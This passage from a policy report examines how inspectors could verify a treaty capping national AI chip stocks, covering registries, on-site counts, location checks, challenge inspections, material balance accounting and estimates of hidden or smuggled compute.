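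On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast.

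An inspector recording these chips as stocks or flows could choose from several numbers. The cap allowed about 850,000 H200s. The US government had approved ten buyers, so their licenses may have covered up to 1 million. About 600,000 were reportedly in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

Nvidia's sales do not match the reported stockpile either. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At the average H100 prices that Epoch AI estimated for 2024, this would pay for 75,000 to 96,000 chips, while the reported 600,000 would cost $15 billion to $19 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the reported stockpile may be too large. If legal, licensed sales by a public company can leave this much doubt, inspectors would need to record when each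 chip ships, arrives and is installed.

### Tracking first and freezing later

Neither American rule began with a count of the chips that the importing country already had. A treaty could also begin without such a count and still end with a ceiling on stocks. The parties would track all new chips for a few years while their stocks continued to grow, then set the ceiling. If 1 million H100e were hidden before the agreement, they would make up 5 percent of the world's total under an immediate freeze, but 0.6 percent if stocks tripled twice before the freeze began.

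However, waiting two years would make the frozen stock nine times as large and let the race continue in the meantime. A country with more chips would also need less time to catch up if it later broke the agreement, as in Gan's model of a pause. If growth slowed, the wait would be longer. Epoch AI expects the world's compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, and if it only doubled each year, a ninefold increase would take a little over three years.

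If two countries trust each other's first count to within a few percent, waiting makes little sense, because it would allow ninefold growth in order to dilute a small error. Waiting makes more sense when one country's stock is small and uncertain. One million hidden H100e would add 50% to the roughly 2 million that China was thought to have at the end of 2025, and a freeze would preserve that advantage.

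## How would inspectors build and maintain a verified inventory?

Inspectors have to establish how many chips each party has and then keep the count current, whether a ceiling takes effect at once or after years of growth. They have to do this even though a party may try to deceive them. Their basic tool is a registry of chips and their locations, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in seven of the eight proposals they compared.

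The table lists the steps in order. Any times given are estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and assume that governments strongly support the effort.

| Step | What it establishes | Access it needs | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the covered chips | Which hardware the limit applies to | None | Yes |
| Declare the starting stock | What each party claims to have, and where | Owners' and sellers' records | Yes, within a year |
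| Count chips at each site | Whether the declared chips are there | Entry to server rooms | Yes, within a year |
| Install cameras, seals and exit checks | Whether chips have stayed since the count | Permanent equipment on site | Cameras now, exit checks within two years, seals on chips in one to five |
| Track new chips | How many chips join the stock | Factories and shipping records | Yes at the main factories, less so among resellers |
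| Check transfers and destruction | Whether chips that leave the register really moved or ceased to exist | Advance notice and a chance to watch | Yes |
| Check location over the internet | Roughly where a working chip is | A network connection | Early versions only, two to four years for a better one |
| Make challenge inspections | Whether a suspected site holds undeclared chips | Entry at short notice | Technically yes, if governments consent |

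### Why follow chips instead of searching for data centers?

Inspectors could instead look for data centers and count the chips inside. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on this, mainly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. In their example, a government splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers. Each site has 5,000 chips and draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, so such a site would not stand out. Splitting the training run might make it 30 percent more expensive, which a government could afford. Chips also improve each year, doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, a site could match 5,000 H100s with less than 0.6 megawatts after five years.

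Searching data centers for AI chips would also waste effort and meet resistance. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity, so most of the buildings inspectors visited would have contained no AI chips. Some would have held classified government networks. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Once inspectors have recorded a chip there, its owner has to account for it later, wherever it is.

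This argument is convincing for chips made after an agreement begins, but weaker for the millions that already exist, because nobody recorded them centrally when they were made. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to do both, but to rely mainly on tracking chips. Their example is also more worrying for a limit on training runs than for a limit on total compute. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s would add only 0.25 percent to a stock of 2 million, and all 20 such sites together would add 5 percent.

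### Which chips to count

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. A single GB200 NVL72 rack qualifies, as do three eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

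The drafters set the threshold at 16 H100s partly to leave hobbyists alone, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also considered smaller clusters increasingly hard to find. The exemption makes sense for their limit on training runs, which so few chips would take years to reach, but it would leave a gap in a limit on total compute. Ten thousand separate groups of 16 would add up to 160,000 H100e, or 8 percent of a stock of 2 million. The draft forbids owners to break up clusters to escape monitoring, but governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips. A treaty limiting total compute would have to count small groups too, at least from sales records, even if inspectors never visited them.

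Gaming hardware raises a similar problem. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as chips made for AI. Exempting them would spare inspectors from monitoring millions of private computers but would leave some compute outside the total.

The register also has to list the model of each chip, so that inspectors can convert the count to H100e.

### The first declaration

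Under the draft treaty, each country has 120 days to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register gives the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and describes the links between them. The country must update it at least every 90 days.

The draft's appendix sets a slower schedule. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have until the second year to find the smallest. The main text and the appendix therefore give different deadlines for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. This difference has little effect on a national total, because a few large facilities hold the vast majority of chips.

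Inspectors would check the declarations against sales records from chip makers and server companies. The United States has no ready-made register, even of the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has records of cumulative shipments, but not of what is at each site now. The bureau does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centers that it has approved under one program, so officials would not have to design the paperwork from scratch.

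Older treaties began with declarations too. The naval powers exchanged lists of their capital ships and tonnage in 1922, and the START I parties exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms.

Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips and relying on growth to make the old ones a small share of the total. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. This is right if the fear is a secret training run, since 10,000 hidden chips can do the same run however many others exist, but the share matters more for the balance between two countries.

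### Moving chips into fewer places

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are, with added monitoring. Owners of clusters with less than 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to a larger facility, but could still own them and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

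In the draft, consolidation lets inspectors monitor what the chips are doing and makes the chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A treaty that only counted chips would need consolidation less, and governments might resist gathering their chips where a rival could easily destroy them. But fewer sites would still mean fewer visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Monitoring several hundred large data centers would be a task of similar size.

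### Counting the chips at a site

Before a visit, the owner would send inspectors a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors would then compare the list with the chips in the racks, checking a random sample rather than every chip. If 1 percent of the chips on the list are missing, a random sample of 300 from the list has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent are missing, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

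Inspectors need to sample from both the declared list and the racks. They can find missing chips, which may now be at a secret site, by picking serial numbers from the list and asking to see those chips. To find chips that the owner never declared, they can pick racks at random and check the serial numbers of the chips in them against the list.

A serial number on a label is weak evidence that a server is genuine, because labels can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set up non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, to replace machines they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the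 identity of everyone who meets them, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger test uses the secret cryptographic key stored in many AI chips. The inspector sends a random number to a running chip, and the chip uses its key to produce an answer that a copy without the key could not.

Inspectors can also count chips remotely by having staff walk through the building with a camera and telling them which racks to open. Avellar and Grunewald consider this less reliable than visiting in person because the owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

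In another method, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. Owners already replace some chips in normal operation. Researchers observed a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, but a sample of 300 from a site with 10,000 chips is 3 percent, almost seven times that rate. This method would therefore work better with one sample drawn from a whole country than with a separate sample from each site. The United States and China would probably also need a jointly run office to receive the chips, since neither would want the other to handle them alone.

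### Cameras, seals and exits

A chip count can become outdated once inspectors leave, so they could install cameras that show whether anyone removes, adds or replaces chips before their next visit. The IAEA uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering to watch nuclear material when no inspector is present. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which detect movement around the equipment, so that faking a video feed would not be enough to hide a change.

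An inspector who finds an unbroken seal on a rack or crate can assume the contents have not changed and skip the recount. Scher and Thiergart expect seals on the chips themselves to take longer to develop.

Inspectors could also monitor the exits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry such a missile as it left a former missile factory. AI chips are harder to control this way because one person can carry several in a box, but exit checks would still make it difficult to remove thousands unnoticed.

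### New chips, transfers and scrap

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factories that make its processor and memory through packaging, testing and assembly to a declared site. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each company along the way would record when it received the chip and who received it next. These records would form a chain of custody, which Harack and colleagues also recommend for the supply of AI hardware.

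Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China does not recognize as a state, so inspectors would need an unusual legal arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China would also have to admit foreign inspectors to its own chip factories, or they would have to rely on China's own count of its new chips.

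Chips are easier to track near the start of the supply chain than near the end. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which sell on to many small resellers around the world. Paper records of these sales are easy to forge, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips despite American export controls. A treaty could shorten the chain by requiring factories and server makers to deliver directly to declared sites.

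After installation, the owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving a chip, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, which inspectors could watch. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. These rules make it harder for owners to report chips as scrapped while keeping them.

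Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips is technically sufficient today. If tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones can reach a secret site afterward.

### Checking location over the internet

Inspectors can also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a short message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The method can often distinguish between countries, but not between buildings. It is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1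 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that nobody has copied its key, but a slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the owner may have delayed the signal. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so if inspectors use its usual speed to estimate distance, a cheater with a faster private line can make a distant chip seem close. A chip in a crate or disconnected from the network does not reply at all. Location checks can therefore confirm that declared chips are roughly where they should be, but they cannot find undeclared ones.

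Developers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100s, and Nvidia is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. In March 2026, the industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

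The Chip Security Act might not lead to location checks over the internet. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose other methods, including periodic inspections. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation.

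Catching smugglers is also easier than checking on a rival government. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips could not protect their keys from a state with advanced laboratories and physical access to the hardware. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

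Both governments would also have to trust the mechanism. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would have reason to worry about what else an American location device was doing, and the United States would have the same worry about one from Huawei.

### Challenge inspections

Every step so far depends on sites or chips that inspectors already know about. A challenge inspection lets them visit a place that a country has not declared. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party presents credible evidence, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

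The draft's weak point is that an inspection requires consensus on an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators could fix this by letting an inspection go ahead unless most members of a larger council objected, but the great powers might then refuse to sign.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. This would discourage obstruction, but the presumption can be wrong, as it was when Iraq obstructed inspectors after suspending its weapons programs.

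The 24-hour delay matters more at small sites than at large ones. Nobody could remove 50,000 chips from a data center in that time, but a few people with a truck could empty a site with a hundred.

### Balancing the books

The formula for how a stock changes each year also gives inspectors a test for missing chips. Nuclear inspectors use the same method, called material balance accounting, for uranium and plutonium:

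unexplained difference = opening count + receipts − shipments − losses − closing count

Here is an invented example for one country over one year. It assumes all the chips are H100s and uses the replacement rate of 0.45 percent for losses.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 2,000,000 |
| Received from factories and from abroad | + 600,000 |
| Shipped abroad | − 150,000 |
| Destroyed under supervision | − 9,000 |
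| Expected closing stock | 2,441,000 |
| Closing count | 2,433,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 8,000 |

Whether 8,000 missing chips suggest cheating depends on how accurate the entries are. Suppose the typical error is 2,000 for each of the two counts, 1,000 for receipts, 500 for shipments and 100 for losses. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is

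√(2,000² + 2,000² + 1,000² + 500² + 100²) ≈ 3,000

If errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest country would show a shortage of more than twice the typical error, about 6,100 chips, roughly once in 44 years. It would show a shortage of more than three times the typical error, about 9,100 chips, once in 740 years. The shortage of 8,000 chips falls between the two, so inspectors should demand an explanation, but it would not yet count as a violation under a treaty that set the threshold at three times the typical error.

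A second year would probably settle the matter. If another 8,000 chips went missing, the total would be 16,000, while the typical error would rise only to about 3,200, because the first year's closing count is also the second year's opening count and any mistake in it cancels out. A country that diverts chips steadily is therefore much easier to catch than one that diverts them once.

Chips are better suited to this method than most nuclear material. Plutonium in a processing plant can be dissolved in liquid or stuck in pipes, so even honest operators cannot measure it exactly. Chips can be counted individually and have serial numbers. If inspectors read every serial number, they could reduce the counting error almost to zero and give the government a list of the 8,000 missing chips.

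Nuclear inspectors, however, have a clearer threshold for concern. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity because a state might be able to make a bomb with it. For chips, the threshold depends on the agreement's purpose. Eight thousand chips are a third of a percent of this country's stock and would hardly change the balance with a rival. But under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 8,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half.

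A country can also cheat while its records match what inspectors count. It may never have declared some of its chips, may make others in a secret factory, or may put convincing fakes in the racks. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where its inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a country, including evidence from outside the declared sites.

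### Counting chips and checking what they compute

Baker and colleagues address the harder problem of checking the models, data and code that run on thousands of chips for months. They divide it into four tasks: confirming that declared models came from the declared work, testing those models, accounting for everything that known data centers do, and making sure there are no hidden ones. A limit on total compute requires only the last task, plus a count of the chips at known sites.

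They propose six layers of verification for the whole problem, which work largely independently. The table also shows what each layer could contribute to the simpler job of counting.

| Layer | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | Use in a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but serious weaknesses remain | Confirms a chip's identity and rough location |
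| Devices that record data passing between chips | Need more development | Little |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of declared work | Need more development | Rough check on how many chips are running |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready with little preparation | Can reveal hidden chips |
| Interviews with staff | Ready with little preparation | Can reveal hidden chips |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Can reveal hidden chips |

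The layers that help most in finding undeclared hardware are ready today. Other layers need years of research, but they mainly show what chips are doing, which inspectors do not need to know for a count.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data center computations after five years of serious effort, but not today. They prefer devices outside the chip, such as monitors in network equipment, which engineers might design and install after several months of concentrated work. Chips with new built-in mechanisms would take several years to become a large part of the world's stock.

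The two groups disagree about how much inspectors can rely on what people tell them. Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, if fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest mainly on interviews and whistleblowers, because a government can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep inspectors away from them. Their doubt seems justified for a small project, but a hidden stock large enough to change the balance between two countries would involve many more builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

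Counting chips is much easier than checking their use, as a rough calculation shows. In 90 days, a data center with 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours, and its owner could use each of those hours differently. Under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 percent of the total. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of what the chips did over those three months, probably by rerunning some of the work on computers that both governments trust. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss 130 of them if they made an error of 1.3 percent.

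## How much compute could a state hide?

Inspectors can count the chips in a known building almost exactly, but they have no record of chips that nobody declared. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to bring most AI chips into monitored sites, but harder to give each party good reason to believe that the other isn't running a secret AI project on undeclared chips.

Analysts can't measure a hidden stock of chips directly, so they try to estimate its maximum size in two ways. In accounting, they estimate how many chips companies have made and subtract those with a known owner, which leaves roughly the most that anyone could be hiding in total. In detection, they estimate how large a single site could be without showing up in satellite images or power records.

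Koopmanschap and Barten use both methods. They start from the principle that inspectors must control any group of chips large enough to break an agreement, and they divide the work into three problems: stopping the use of chips at monitored sites to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten think violations at monitored sites and secret chip production can be prevented, even for small clusters. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt chip production, because only a handful of factories make the essential parts. Nobody can currently build a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips. Finding existing chips gets harder as sites get smaller, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of an agreement to fail first. The eight proposals they compared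 focus more on preventing violations at monitored sites than on finding hidden chips.

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten base their accounting limit on Epoch AI's ownership data. They give the total as 20.2 million chips, but the unit appears to be H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of these to named companies. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave on the order of 1 million H100e unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center by compute, holds about 1.1 million H100e.

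The figure of 1 million is a judgment, since Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate how much of the remainder analysts could trace. It is also a small difference between two large estimates. If chip makers had sold 5 percent more than Epoch AI thinks, there would be another million H100e that nobody had looked for, and Epoch AI has already corrected its total once by about that much. The ownership figures also have errors, because Epoch AI builds them from company disclosures, other analysts' estimates and its own estimates of chip sales. The limit is least reliable for chips made in China, because estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

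A ledger of who owns each chip doesn't show where the chips are. A government could move chips from a well-known company to a secret site, and the ledger would still list the company as their owner. Inspectors would discover the move at the first physical count, when the company couldn't show them the chips.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the chance of finding a site falls sharply. Their argument rests mainly on cooling equipment:

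| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, but only 3 percent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets; 3 percent of commercial buildings have central chillers |
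| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | Small packaged units | 43 percent of commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s need only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and a building that small rarely has a large array of cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100s has equipment that would look normal on a hotel. Building statistics support this contrast less clearly than they first appear to, because 3 percent of smaller buildings have cooling towers and 3 percent of all buildings have central chillers. The larger site stands out because it has so much cooling equipment for its size.

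The only direct test comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might begin to succeed anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that it always fails on small sites, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

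Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e depends on this single analysis. They think the analysis is enough to show that a site of that size can be detected, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in open research.

The limit also depends on which chips the site uses. Huawei's data center at Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so a 10-megawatt site with similar chips would hold about 4,800 H100e. With newer, more efficient chips, a site of the same power would hold more than 10,000.

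### What power records add

A data center draws power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would therefore notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but could not tell from the load alone that AI chips were responsible, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines are another possible source of such a load. US energy officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide (a 70 percent interval), which is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

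With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the list of data centers alone grows to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary American businesses also use about that much power.

Power records are most useful together with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Suppose satellites miss 30 percent of sites of a certain size and power records miss 40 percent. If the errors are unrelated, the two methods together miss only 12 percent. But a state hiding a site will try to defeat both, so the errors would be related in the cases that matter most. Unlike satellite images, power records also require the cooperation of the other country's utilities.

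### What Epoch AI's catalog shows

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI's data center catalog. The version they used covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and the catalog now covers about 46 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems and estimates that the dataset included 10 to 20 percent of existing systems.

This progress is good evidence that outsiders can find large sites, but it is little evidence about sites near 10 megawatts, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to start failing. The 96 data centers that Epoch AI now covers have an average capacity of 157 megawatts for their computers, or 15.1 gigawatts in total.

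The catalog also benefits from publicity, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from announcements, news reports or other databases before it looks at any images. Its analysts once read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the company's standard buildings. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A secret project would produce fewer leads, especially in a country with less public information. For this reason, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on large clusters as lower bounds.

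### Sites that a state tries to hide

The limit of 10 megawatts assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is close to the average for sites in Epoch AI's catalog.

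Koopmanschap and Barten give no probabilities for this range, and they list active concealment as a question for further research. The range is best read as an informed guess about how much compute a determined state might hide.

One of the few detailed studies of a particular kind of hidden site, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), examines whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100e in data centers on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common faults in such clusters need someone to handle the equipment. Only a wealthy state willing to accept high costs and long delays could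 do this underwater. Teague and colleagues conclude that such sites are less likely than hidden ones on land, though the risk is not zero.

One study suggests that a hidden cluster is hardest to keep secret while people build or repair it. This is less reassuring for an agreement that limits total compute, because idle chips held in reserve would count toward the limit but need far less attention than chips in a training run.

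To hide a large total, a state would need either very large sites or many smaller ones. Suppose it wants to hide 500,000 H100e, and the chance of discovery at each site is independent of the others. The chances of discovery here are invented:

| Hidden sites | Size of each | Chance of finding each one | Chance that all stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 H100e | 50% | 3% |
| 50 | 10,000 H100e | 5% | 8% |
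| 500 | 1,000 H100e | 1% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 1,000 H100e | 0.1% | 61% |

The last two rows differ only in the chance of finding a very small site, which nobody has measured. If it is as high as 1 percent and the hidden stock is large, at least one site will very likely be found. If it is one in a thousand, detection provides little protection and inspectors have to rely on accounting. Finding one site would prove a violation and give inspectors a reason to look harder, though it would not reveal the others.

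### Smuggling as a test of accounting

Chip smuggling to China is the best available test of how well outsiders can account for chips that someone wants to hide. The United States has restricted exports since 2022, the main seller is a public company, and journalists and prosecutors have investigated for years. Even so, estimates of how many chips reached China illegally have very wide ranges.

Early forecasts of chip smuggling were too low. CNAS (2023) expected that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* cited six news outlets whose reporting suggested that tens to hundreds of thousands were smuggled in 2024. The United States had tightened its export rules in October 2023, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle.

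Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggled compute, a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper estimates smuggling both at diversion, when chips leave legal supply chains, and at resale, when they reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

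To estimate diversion, the analysts added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of that compute. They then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For example, prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI assumes that the true amount is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

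Finally, they adjusted for smuggling that nobody has discovered, and this step determines most of the result. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, and its assumption that reporting is about 80 percent accurate, leaves roughly 150,000 H100e. Dividing by the share of smuggling that investigators have detected gives the total:

| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
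| 80% | 190,000 H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for diversion and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the uncertain detection rate alone can explain almost all of the range. The analysts set the median detection rate at 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either. Authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and about 33 percent of corporate fraud.

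To estimate resale, the analysts multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Sales per seller are much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The analysts also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

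The combined range is narrower than either separate range because the analysts averaged the results. Averaging is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but both estimates depend partly on the same news reports and probably include some of the same chips. If the analysts had instead treated the estimates as alternatives and drawn each simulated result from one or the other, the lower end of the range would have fallen to around 200,000 and the upper end would have been between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

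### Do the other estimates agree?

Epoch AI compares its figures with earlier ones from CNAS and from Aqib Zakaria at ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total compute through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 H100e (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

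The three medians are close, but the estimates are not independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modeled its resale method on that same estimate. Part of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI's chip count is 23 percent higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its total compute is 47 percent higher because it assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster B200s and B300s.

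Customs data offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, sold at the prices implied by the two big diversion cases, it would equal about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. This range is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but it covers only one route, and the two customs offices may have classified some goods differently.

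Much less of this trade can be traced through shipment records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, sent to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the same prices, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth around $11 billion, roughly 800 times as much. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it could count only chips named in the documents.

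### The Megaspeed count

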